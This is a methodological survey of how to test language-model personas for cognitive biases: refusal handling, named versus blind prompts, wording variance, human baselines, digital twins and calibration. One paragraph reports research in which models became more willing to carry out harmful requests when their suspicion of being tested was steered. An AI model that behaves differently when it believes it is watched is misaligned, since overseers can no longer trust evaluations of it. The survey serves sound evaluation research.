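Either persona made the model much more willing to take part. Naming the experiment increased refusals for the painters' groups and reduced them for groups the prompt openly assigned by coin flip. Perhaps the name made clear that dividing points between invented groups was a harmless exercise.

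When the model answered, it favoured its own group less than people do. In the named condition, it scored 0.22 to 0.25 on favouritism for the painters' groups with no persona or the agreeable one, compared with about 0.35 for people. But these averages exclude the runs in which the model refused, and the share of refusals varied. The model might have favoured its group more, or less, in those runs than in the ones it completed.

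Suppose a model refuses to answer in 24 of 100 runs without a persona and favours its own group in 38 of the other 76. With a persona, it refuses in 2 of 100 runs and favours its own group in 49 of the other 98. Both rates are 50%, so the persona seems to have no effect. But if the model had answered every time, the rate could have been anywhere from 38% to 62% without the persona, and from 49% to 51% with it. Testers should report this range whenever refusals are common.

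Bose's software almost missed the refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, while the model used a curly one. The software labelled the refusals as unreadable answers instead. Testers should read a sample of the answers their software could not score. This is especially important for personas with a past addiction or a violent childhood, because safety training may make a model refuse to play them, and the control persona with the green front door would not trigger the same refusals.

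### Personas that decide the result

One of the two failed experiments tested whether receiving a favour makes people more likely to grant a burdensome request. The model granted the request 100% of the time with an agreeable persona and almost never with a disagreeable one, whether or not it had received a favour. The persona determined the answer, so the favour could not influence it. Without a persona, a favour made the model more willing in one version of the task and less willing in another.

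The other failure concerns the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their opinion. The benchmark compared the model's estimate with the share of other runs that gave the same opinion. Because one model mostly repeats itself, that share was close to 0% or 100%, while the model estimated that a modest majority would agree. The model appeared to underestimate agreement by 4 to 19 points, the opposite of the human error. The benchmark should have compared the estimates with the opinions of a real population.

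Prompts that dictate the result are common in simulations of social behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) re-ran a simulation of how fake news spreads. The original prompt told the simulated people to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share of simulated people who came to believe the news fell from 56% to 33%.

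### What a wrong name would settle

PsyAgentBench shows that the name of an experiment can produce an effect, but does not explain why. The named prompt for Asch's experiment includes the word "conformity", which could remind the model of the published findings, tell it what to do, or reveal that somebody is testing it.

Showing the model Asch's lines but telling it that it is taking part in an anchoring study would help to separate these explanations. If gpt-oss-120B still followed the majority about 83% of the time, mentioning any psychology experiment would be enough to produce the effect, which would look like a reaction to being tested. If conformity fell to zero, the particular name used in the original prompt would have caused the effect. Another prompt could mention only "a replication of Asch's 1956 study", which identifies the experiment without describing the behaviour. A model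 that conformed after this prompt would have to know what Asch found. Bose has not yet run the wrong-name control, although the released software supports it.

The benchmark's other limits mostly concern how far its results apply. Only the conformity experiment used more than one model. Each experiment has one textbook scenario and one new one, so the larger framing effect on new material may come from something peculiar to the logistics story. Both personas also nearly state the behaviour being tested. The benchmark covers only conformity among the four biases in persona tests, and there may be no comparable test of discounting, surrogation or the affect heuristic.

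### Recognising an experiment without its name

A model may recognise a famous set-up even in a blind prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* asked six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to work out the purpose of 576 simulations from 350 papers, based on each simulation's instructions. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases. The success rate was about 84% for studies of conformity and peer influence, and about 43% for studies of cognitive bias in social settings. An earlier check of 39 papers with older models had found a rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models, though the sample of papers had also changed.

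Even if a model can identify an experiment when asked, recognition may not influence its answers. A set-up in which five people all name the same wrong line is easy to recognise, yet gpt-oss-120B never followed them in the blind condition. Either it did not recognise Asch's experiment or recognising it did not change its answers.

In other experiments, recognising the test did seem to matter. One simulation tested Fritz Heider's theory that relationships within a group of three tend towards balance, so that a friend's enemy becomes an enemy. The original prompts listed who liked whom, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. Heider's theory appeared in some of the models' reasoning. When the simulated people had to work out the relationships from conversation instead, the figure fell to 34.4%. Conversation alone had a negligible effect, which suggests that hiding the test's purpose was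 important.

The same researchers disguised a conformity experiment by replacing a statement of how many others had chosen each answer with a round-table discussion. The models changed their answers less often in the disguised version. This is weaker evidence about whether the models recognized the test, because a discussion also conveys the majority's opinion less clearly than a count does.

A tester can check whether the model recognizes the test by showing it the finished prompt in a separate conversation and asking what the prompt is meant to test. Asking in the same conversation would reveal the purpose. If the bias is just as strong in versions of the prompt whose purpose the model can't identify, recognition is unlikely to be the cause.

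In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) directly changed how much models suspected a test. They studied three open reasoning models whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user might be testing them, and used a method related to steering to edit the models' parameters so that such remarks became more or less common. Increasing test awareness made the models more willing to carry out harmful requests. Reducing it made two of them less willing but the third, Qwen3-32B, considerably more willing. The experiments tested safety rather than bias, but they show that suspicion of a test doesn't affect every model in the same direction, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

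### Should the prompt explain the experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* recommends keeping the model unaware of the hypothesis and the design. Gui and Toubia recommend almost the opposite. They say the prompt should state which variable the experimenter randomized and the range of values it could have taken.

According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), explaining the design to the model may make it easier to attribute a difference in its responses to the one fact that varied, but it can also change the psychological process that the researcher wants to simulate.

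Telling the model that a detail was chosen at random is probably a bigger problem when the detail is a personal history than when it is a price. A prompt that says "we chose this woman's childhood at random" draws attention to the childhood, and the model may respond with whatever it associates with poverty. Stating her savings and income in both prompts removes some of the unwanted assumptions without drawing attention to the trait. A tester who does explain the design can also run a version without the explanation to see how much it changed the result.

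### Wording error and sampling error

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different rates, in addition to the chance variation between runs of one prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a study that takes one answer per prompt can mistake this chance variation for an effect of the wording.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* summarises a study by Pagliaro (2026) that measured both for 11 biases in eight models. For most of the biases, the error from the choice of wording was larger than the sampling error. Many effects were statistically significant when the analysis counted individual runs, but failed a stricter test of whether they persisted across wordings. The study also found little or no sunk-cost effect in any of the models, in line with the result for gpt-oss-120B.

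A calculation shows why more runs don't solve the problem. Suppose a persona takes the early money about half the time, and that its rate varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. With W wordings and N runs in total, the standard error of the average rate, in percentage points, is roughly:

√(10²/W + 50²/N)

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
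| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.1 points |

All three rows use 1,000 runs. With a single wording, even 10,000 runs would leave an error of 10 points.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from random sampling separately from variation due to wording. It runs one wording ten times with different random seeds, then runs 30 wordings, combining three tones with ten persona descriptions, with the randomness set to zero. When refusals leave fewer than two usable answers, the study records the variation as undefined, because recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

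Estimates differ on how much wording matters. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, using five very different personas and five equivalent versions of each part of the prompt. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option labels (such as "A/B" or "1/2") shifted the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of the questions, these superficial changes explained more of the variation than the choice of persona, so relabelling the options could change the answers more than switching personas.

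*BiAxisBias* (2026) found a smaller effect in eight models. Two wordings of a question led to different answers 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% for two runs of the same wording. With so few models, the analysis could not rule out that wording made no difference. The two results are compatible, because Schwager and colleagues tested small models and also changed instructions and symbols.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) shows a practical way to produce prompt variants. Each prompt has an opening, instructions, a task and a closing line. The researchers wrote three versions of every part except the task and arranged the parts in two different orders, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 prompts. They did not reword the task because using a language model to do so could have introduced that model's biases. In a persona test, every variant should appear both with and without the trait,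 so that the wording can't favour either condition.

The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. In *CogBias* (2026), three models picked the first option in 77% to 79% of the tests designed to detect this habit, and in other tests 30% to 66% of their choices depended on the order. The tester should report the results for each order separately, as with the Claude models that favoured the second investment.

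### Tests of many biases at once

Large test batteries use generated variants of each test to cover many situations. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail meant to cause the bias. In the anchoring test, a manager decides what percentage of a budget to spend on something. One prompt asks for the percentage directly, and the other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than, say, 87%.

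For each of 30 biases, GPT-4o filled in the details of 200 management scenarios five times, producing 30,000 tests. Shared details were copied from one prompt of each pair to the other. The researchers checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

Varying the scenarios protects against results that depend on a single story, the main weakness of PsyAgentBench. But Malberg and colleagues did not compare named and blind prompts. Their score also does not show the size of some effects. It is the difference between two answers' distances from a reference point, divided by the larger distance. If one answer is exactly at the reference point, the score is equally extreme whether the other is one step away or ten.

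Knipper and colleagues started from 220 scenarios that psychologists had helped to write, made 25 versions of each, and presented every version with five levels of detail. More detail reduced by up to 14.9% the availability bias, which is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It increased by up to 8.8% the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances explain. Extra text can therefore change a bias, which is another reason to give the control persona a description of the same length.

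The score in this battery is the share of answers that fit the bias, and there is no matching neutral prompt to compare them with. One example offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an average payoff of 150, and choosing the certain coins counts as biased. Someone who simply dislikes risk would make the same choice, so some of the answers that count as biased have other explanations.

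*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports classic experiments run on several families of models. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, while in tasks about beliefs their answers were often rational. The trend in the preference tasks may partly be because these models know the published experiments better. Comparing named and blind versions of those tasks would help to test this.

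A single score for all biases would hide most of these differences. Bose objects to such scores because no single mechanism corresponds to an average of conformity that depends on a name, anchoring that depends on knowledge and an absent sunk-cost effect. Bose also dropped a plan to give each PsyAgentBench experiment one score for its match to the human result, because the scores hid differences in kind between the experiments. For a persona test, reporting each bias separately, along with the checks it has passed, is more useful.

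| False effect | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls a published result | The effect appears on the textbook task but not on new material | Use a new task with the same structure |
| The experiment's name acts as an instruction | The effect appears only when the prompt includes the name | Add a blind condition and a wrong name |
| The model recognises an unnamed experiment | The effect shrinks when the set-up is disguised | Ask about the prompt's purpose in a separate conversation |
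| The persona dictates the answer | Rates stay near 0% or 100% whatever the experiment changes | Remove words that describe the behaviour |
| The question leaves no room for an effect | The model gives the same answer in nearly every run | Adjust the stakes before the main test |
| The model uses the only information it has | The effect appears only when the model can't know the answer | Include questions about which it has partial knowledge |
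| One wording produces the effect | The effect changes size or direction when the prompt is reworded | Use many wordings, each with and without the trait |
| Position or labels decide the choice | The model keeps choosing the same place or symbol | Swap them and report each version separately |
| Refusals remove some of the runs | Refusal rates differ between conditions | Count refusals and report the range of possible results |
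| Repeated runs stand in for a population | Nearly all runs agree with one another | Compare the answers with data from real people |

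## Comparing the model's bias with human data

If a persona still shows the bias after these checks, the tester can compare it with human data. The data must come from people who did the same task both with and without the trigger, which is the detail that should cause the bias. In a conformity test the trigger is the majority's wrong answer, and in the ward example it is the report on the length of stay.

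### Effect, group difference and amplification

Three quantities describe the result:

Effect = rate of biased choices with the trigger − rate without it

Group difference = effect with the trait − effect without the trait

Amplification ratio = model's effect / human effect

The table shows an invented case.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the trait | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
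| People with the trait | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Model without the trait | 10% | 59% | 49 points |
| Model with the trait | 12% | 63% | 51 points |

Averaged over the groups with and without the trait, the effect is 20 points in people and 50 in the model, an amplification ratio of 2.5. The difference between the groups is 10 points in people but only 2 in the model. A tester who ran only personas with the trait would see an effect of 51 points in the model, compared with 25 in people, and might blame a stereotype about people with the trait, although the model is almost as biased without it (49 points).

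Each figure should have a 95% interval. With 500 people in each of the four human conditions, and as many independent answers from the model, the interval for the ratio of 2.5 is about 2.0 to 3.1. The group differences are much less certain. The interval is 2 to 18 points for the human difference and -5 to 9 for the model's, and the 8-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 11. These data would establish that the model amplifies the bias, but not that the trait affects the bias less in the model than in people. When the two groups are equally large, a group difference has twice the margin of error of the average effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as much data.

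The ratio of the model's effect to the human effect is useless when the human effect is close to zero. If people show an effect of 1 point and the model shows 10, the ratio is 10, but a slightly different human sample could have given an effect of -1 point and a ratio of -10. In that case the tester should report the 9-point gap instead.

### Repeated answers are not separate people

Suchecki and Florès found that repeated answers from one persona vary much less than the answers of real people who share its attributes. Treating 20 such answers as if they came from 20 people makes the intervals far too narrow.

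The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two answers to the same item are than answers to different items. At 0 every answer is new information, and at 1 every repeat duplicates the first. With N answers in total and m answers per item, the data are worth about this many independent answers:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a test has 8 items, the model answers each one 20 times, and ρ is 0.6. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, so the 160 answers give about as much information as 13 independent answers.

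| Items | Answers to each | Total answers | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 13 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 13 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 57 |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 160 |

For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is 8 percentage points with 160 independent answers and 27 with 13. Running the same 8 items 1,000 times each hardly reduces this margin.

The best remedy is therefore to write more items. The analysis should also account for the clustering, either with a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between items separately, or by resampling whole items instead of single answers. If every item appears both with and without the trigger, the tester can more simply compute one effect per item and analyse those 8 numbers. The resulting interval can be narrower than the one calculated above, because anything that makes the model favour the earlier payment in both versions of an item cancels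 out. Runs of the same persona should also be treated as a cluster, since 50 of them still sample only one persona.

Stable answers from one model also don't show that another model would give the same ones. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked open models how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top-ranked destinations stabilised after a few repetitions. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five less than 13% of the time, and model size affected the distribution more than the details of the prompt did.

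Testers should report the variance of the answers alongside the mean, because a persona sample can match the human average even when its answers hardly vary. They should also register a plan in advance that specifies the model version, the items and wordings, the main comparison, how refusals will be treated, and whether amplification will be measured as a ratio or a difference. Agreement with human data can depend heavily on the set-up, as it did for GPT-3's survey answers, so a tester who chooses the set-up after seeing the results can make a model look much more human than it is.

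### Larger effects in 156 experiments

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) makes the broadest comparison of effect sizes. It repeats 156 experiments from psychology and management journals, all of which used written scenarios, on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.

| | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 73–81% |
| Interactions replicated | 46–63% |
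| Significant result where the original found none | 68–83% |
| Size of effects compared with people | about 2–3 times |

A main effect is the overall influence of one factor, such as the trigger. In an interaction, one factor changes the influence of another. A group difference is an interaction because the trait changes the influence of the trigger, so the lower replication rate for interactions is more relevant to a persona test. Replication was also less common for experiments on race, gender and ethics.

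Effects two to three times as large in models as in people may overstate the amplification, because the measure depends on how much the answers vary. Cui and colleagues used Fisher's Z, which is based on a correlation and so compares an effect with the spread of the answers. Suppose a scenario raises ratings by half a point on a seven-point scale in both people and a model, but the standard deviation is 1.5 points among people and 0.5 in the model. Fisher's Z is then 0.17 for people and 0.48 for the model, nearly three times as large, although the ratings rose by the same amount. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their models' data were less noisy. Some of the excess may still be real, but measuring how much requires a comparison in the original units.

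Low noise may also explain why the models showed effects where the original studies found none. A trivial change in wording can shift a model's answers slightly but consistently, and a significance test will detect the shift. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects, but it is hard to believe that more than two thirds of them did.

*Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, a pilot study by Wong and Maier, used a stricter human comparison and reached a less favourable result. It compared models with Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories repeated published psychology studies on large new samples. The models' results matched the project's in direction and significance in 37.5% of studies when the models had personas and in 7.7% when they had none. These percentages seem to represent only about 6 of 16 studies and 1 of 13, so the exact rates mean little. Adding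 personas also made the answers 2.4 times as variable on average. The choice of comparison matters because a published finding that fails with new participants is a poor baseline, and a model may reproduce it simply because the original paper was in its training data.

### Amplified biases in moral choices

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares how people and models respond to the same problems. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) took part in the first study, which used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for doing nothing, called omission bias, than people did.

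The problems about helping others show the effect most clearly. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps many people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time. Making altruism the passive option had an effect of about 50 percentage points in the models. The effect in people was close to zero, so a ratio of the two would not be meaningful.

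The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. A second study, with 474 new participants, found this bias again on reworded dilemmas. A third used everyday quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum and asked about both doing something and not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. The models' gaps were therefore 2.1 to 7.3 times as large, but Dolan writes that people did not show this bias, which suggests that their 4.6 points may be little more than noise. It is safer to say that the models' gaps were 5 to 29 points larger. The comparison was between models and people in general, so it does not cover differences between groups.

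Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, split this kind of gap into its components. A "no" can reflect a real judgement about the action, but it can also reflect a tendency to answer any question in the negative, a preference for the word "no", or a preference for whichever option comes last. Huang separated these by independently varying the question, the order and the labels across 20 dilemmas, using ten recent models in 23 configurations. Each component ranges from -1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

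Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total yes-no bias of -0.91, of which -0.70 came from the word and -0.21 from the position. Beyond that, it had no clear tendency to answer in the negative. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-no questions, at -0.08. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced the words, it leaned by 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the same action. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias of this kind. There was no human comparison, so the results don't show whether newer models still amplify human biases.

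The experiment used 1.35 million model calls, but Huang rightly calculated the intervals from the dilemmas, at most 18 per comparison, so the number of calls didn't make the results look more precise than they were. The most practical finding for a persona test is that it can do without a set answer format. When the models stated their decisions in prose and another model classified them, two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the decisions that both scored.

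### Can personas beat a lookup table?

A test of a persona's accuracy needs a simple baseline. If 60% of retired women in a survey give one answer, guessing that answer for every retired woman is right 60% of the time. A simulated retired woman who is right 55% of the time is less accurate than that guess.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, applied this test to two Claude and two Llama models. The human answers came from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and a version of the World Values Survey that covered 63 countries. They built a lookup table from half of the respondents and scored it on people from the other half. For each person, the table returned the most common answer among people with similar demographic traits. The models received the same traits as a persona.

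| Share of individual answers predicted correctly | American attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 59% | about 39% |
| Best model result | 59% | 28% |
| Worst model result | 50% | 17% |

The language models at best tied with the table on American attitudes, and they did 11 to 22 points worse on values. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62% on the American questions. Giving the language models credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion. The language models were much better at predicting the overall distribution of answers. When prompted for a probability for each option, they came close to the real distribution for the American survey.

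The models also exaggerated group differences. People's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Gaps between groups were two to four times as large in the models' answers as in people's, and in 50% to 72% of comparisons the models picked the wrong group as the most extreme. Larger models did no better.

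These results concern the level of an answer, so they don't imply that the models exaggerate how much a trait changes the effect of a trigger. The models could just as well understate it, as in the invented case above. Wang and colleagues' experiment on life events suggests that they do, since the personas' demographic traits hardly changed how they responded to an event.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the lookup table uses human answers to the same question the model is tested on. Researchers usually want simulated people for questions that nobody has asked yet, and no such table exists for those questions. Chen and colleagues also tested only demographic personas and don't extend their conclusion to richer ones.

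### Digital twins

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's detailed record. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected such records from 2,058 Americans, who each spent nearly two and a half hours answering 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and preferences. The questions included 16 classic experiments on biases. The researchers had models predict each person's answers to these experiments and a pricing study from the rest of that person's record. They also asked participants those questions again about two weeks later.

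The second round shows how consistent people are with themselves. Their two sets of answers matched with 81.7% accuracy, with partial credit for numbers that were partly wrong. The twins, run on GPT-4.1 mini, scored 71.7%, and random answers scored 59.2%. The twins reached 88% of the human score, but random guessing reached 72% of the human score. The twins closed about 56% of the gap between the random and human scores.

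Researchers often treat the human retest score as a ceiling, although a predictor can exceed it. Suppose someone randomly chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time. Their choices on a test and a retest will match 68% of the time, while a predictor that always predicts tea will be right 80% of the time. The retest score is still the natural benchmark, because it accounts for human inconsistency that testers could otherwise mistake for model error.

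Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the exercise with six other models, several of them newer. Accuracy stayed between 67.8% and 72.0%. The models matched the human sample on between 5 (Gemma 4 31B) and 11 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of the 16 bias effects. In several experiments, the twins showed less bias than the people they copied.

| | People | Twins, GPT-4.1 mini | Twins, later tests |
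|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that prevents a 10% risk | about 45% | 4% | 0.2% to 9.4% in five models |
| Always bet on the likelier outcome, which is the best strategy | about 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Buy more because of money already spent | Yes | Reversed | Reversed in all but one model |
| Rate risky things as less beneficial | On 3 of 4 items | On 1 of 4 items | One model showed the opposite link |

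The last row tests the affect heuristic, and the twins did poorly on it. The vaccine row seems to contradict Cheung and colleagues, because refusing the vaccine is an omission bias and the twins hardly showed it. This could be because the vaccine question has a simple numerical answer, and Toubia and colleagues suggest that the models may also trust medicine more than people do. Either way, a model can amplify omission bias in one task and show almost none in another, so an amplification ratio applies only to the task it was measured on.

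The twins also reproduced differences between people poorly. For a single question, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was usually below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers to several questions were much higher, but these can be high even if every twin is identical, because nearly everyone rates some items above others. A tester interested in a trait should therefore compare answers to a single question across people. Tigre and Souto cite another study of digital twins that found an average correlation of 0.20 and listed excessive rationality among the twins' faults.

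The data include each person's discount rate and present bias alongside income and education, so a tester could use them as a human baseline for demographic personas even without the twins. Medians are safer than means because a few extreme answers push the average discount rate to about 99 trillion, while the median is 4.83.

### Choosing between two lives

The most favourable result for models comes from Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the human results were public, so it could not have memorised them. The table converts the study's correlations into rates of agreement.

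| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person who read the same two stories | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The same person four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 thus predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that people's answers were effectively random about 30% of the time, and that on average one person in five really preferred the life that most others rejected. One person's choice is therefore a poor guide to another's, and consistently predicting the majority's choice works better, even without any information about the individual. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning.

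Adding each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children didn't meaningfully improve the predictions. Adding answers to eight questions about attitudes, including attitudes to risk and time, didn't help either. The study is good evidence that the model can represent a typical American, but not that giving it a persona makes it represent a particular one.

When people answer more randomly than the model, the human effect looks too small by comparison. If 30% of people answer at random, the measured effect is only 70% of the effect among the rest. Correcting for this in the earlier invented example would raise the human effect from 20 points to about 29 and lower the amplification ratio from 2.5 to 1.75, assuming the model never answers at random. Abdel Haq and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the weight of each attribute by the weight of income, since random answers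 shrink both by the same proportion. By this measure, the values that answer-only GPT-5.4 placed on a longer life and on freedom from hardship at work were within 50% of the human figures. With reasoning, they differed by 50% to 150%.

The model agreed with people on values but differed from them in bias. Which story came first had a small effect on people. The effect on GPT-5.4 was about five times as large and in the opposite direction when it answered without reasoning, and about 1.7 times as large and in the same direction when it reasoned.

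### Conditions for replacing people

A model whose answers differ from people's can still be useful if the differences are regular, because a researcher can learn the pattern from human data and correct for it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows when this correction is valid. The paper focuses on product experiments, but its argument applies to any comparison of two conditions.

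The correction is a calibration function, which gives the average human answer Y for people with traits x when the model's answer is y*:

μ(x, y*) = average of Y, given x and y*

The researcher estimates this function from an experiment with people, applies it to the model's answers in a new experiment, and takes the average with the trigger minus the average without it. Suppose people take the early money 35% of the time in situations where the model takes it 40% of the time, and 55% of the time where the model takes it 90% of the time. If a new trigger moves the model from 40% to 90%, a shift of 50 points, the calibrated estimate of the human effect is 55 minus 35, or 20 points.

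Two conditions, surrogacy and comparability, have to hold. Surrogacy, which is unrelated to surrogation, requires that once the researcher knows the model's answer and the person's traits, knowing whether the trigger was present doesn't help predict the person's choice. A public ballot would violate this if embarrassment changed people's choices but the model's answers stayed the same. Comparability requires the relationship between the model's answers and people's to be the same in the new experiment as in the old one. A function learned from choices about money may be wrong for choices about food.

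Each condition can fail even if the persona sample has the right mix of people. Tigre and Souto distinguish a panel that represents the wrong customers from one that represents the right customers but gives the wrong answers for them. Giving some personas more weight can fix only the first problem.

Persson and colleagues tried calibration on thousands of headline tests from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o mini predicted how often a typical user would click on each headline. Its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the human effect, so the model understated this effect instead of amplifying it. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that a straight-line correction also failed, with an estimate 3.8 standard errors from the human result. Methods that could learn a curved relationship gave estimates within sampling error of the human result.

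Running the model several times for each persona and averaging the answers reduces the random noise that pulls the estimated effect towards zero, although it doesn't add people to the sample. The researcher can then check the calibration on human experiments that weren't used to fit it. Passing that check makes the method credible for similar experiments, but the researcher can't verify either condition for a new kind of trigger without new human data. Headlines are also an unusually easy case, because the treatments are short texts and thousands of past tests exist.

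In a persona test, calibration can correct an exaggerated effect more easily than a missing group difference. If a poor childhood changes the effect by 10 points in people but hardly changes the model's answers, those answers contain almost no difference to calibrate. A function fitted separately to people with and without a poor childhood could produce the 10 points, but that difference would come from the human data. The tester therefore needs a human sample that records people's childhoods as well as their choices, and must repeat the calibration whenever the provider changes the model.

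## Finding where a bias comes from

Calibration can correct a model's bias without revealing its cause, but knowing the cause helps a tester predict whether the next version will share the bias and which change would remove it. A bias has at least four possible sources, and testing for each requires a different comparison.

| Possible source | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Patterns in the text the model learned from | Give different base models the same further training |
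| Training on instructions or human ratings | Compare a model before and after that training |
| Knowledge of what people prefer | Change what the prompt reports about people's choices |
| The way the model reasons | Run the same model with and without written reasoning |

Researchers can also compare small models with large ones, or older models with newer ones, but several possible sources of a bias then change at once. Changing a model's internal activations tests only whether a particular part of the computation influences the bias.

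### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pretraining trains a base model to continue text, using a huge collection of documents. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests and good answers. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers like those human raters preferred.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure thing. The model chose between an 80% chance of $4,000, worth $3,200 on average, and a certain $3,000. In the control version, it chose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The score is the share of runs in which the model chose the $3,000 option when it was certain, minus the share in which it chose that option in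 the control version. Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic.

| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback added | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
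| T5, base | 0.09 | -0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose after tuning, although the results for another bias, the decoy effect, were mixed. Tuning may create the biases, or it may only teach the model to answer the question, which lets an existing tendency show. A base model that doesn't follow the question chooses almost at random in both versions, so its score is near zero. The researchers also scored the two kinds of model differently, taking the most probable answer from a fixed list for the base models and reading the written answer for the tuned ones.

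### The same tuning on different base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from its instruction data. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. If the instruction data determine the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If pretraining determines them, versions of the same base model should have similar biases whatever data they were tuned on.

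The two models suited this design because their original tuning had moved some biases in opposite directions. The certainty effect rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5 but fell from 0.00 to -0.13 in OLMo. Belief bias on valid arguments rose to 0.50 in T5 and fell to -0.32 in OLMo.

Models that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Changing only the random seed also shifted the bias scores, slightly more than it shifted results on factual knowledge, so a difference between two single training runs can be due to chance.

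Both experiments would be explained if tuning reveals a bias and the base model largely determines which one appears. However, this doesn't prove that the bias comes from patterns in human text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, and the experiment groups all these differences under pretraining. Training two copies of one network on different text would isolate the effect of the text, but Itzhak and colleagues judged that too expensive.

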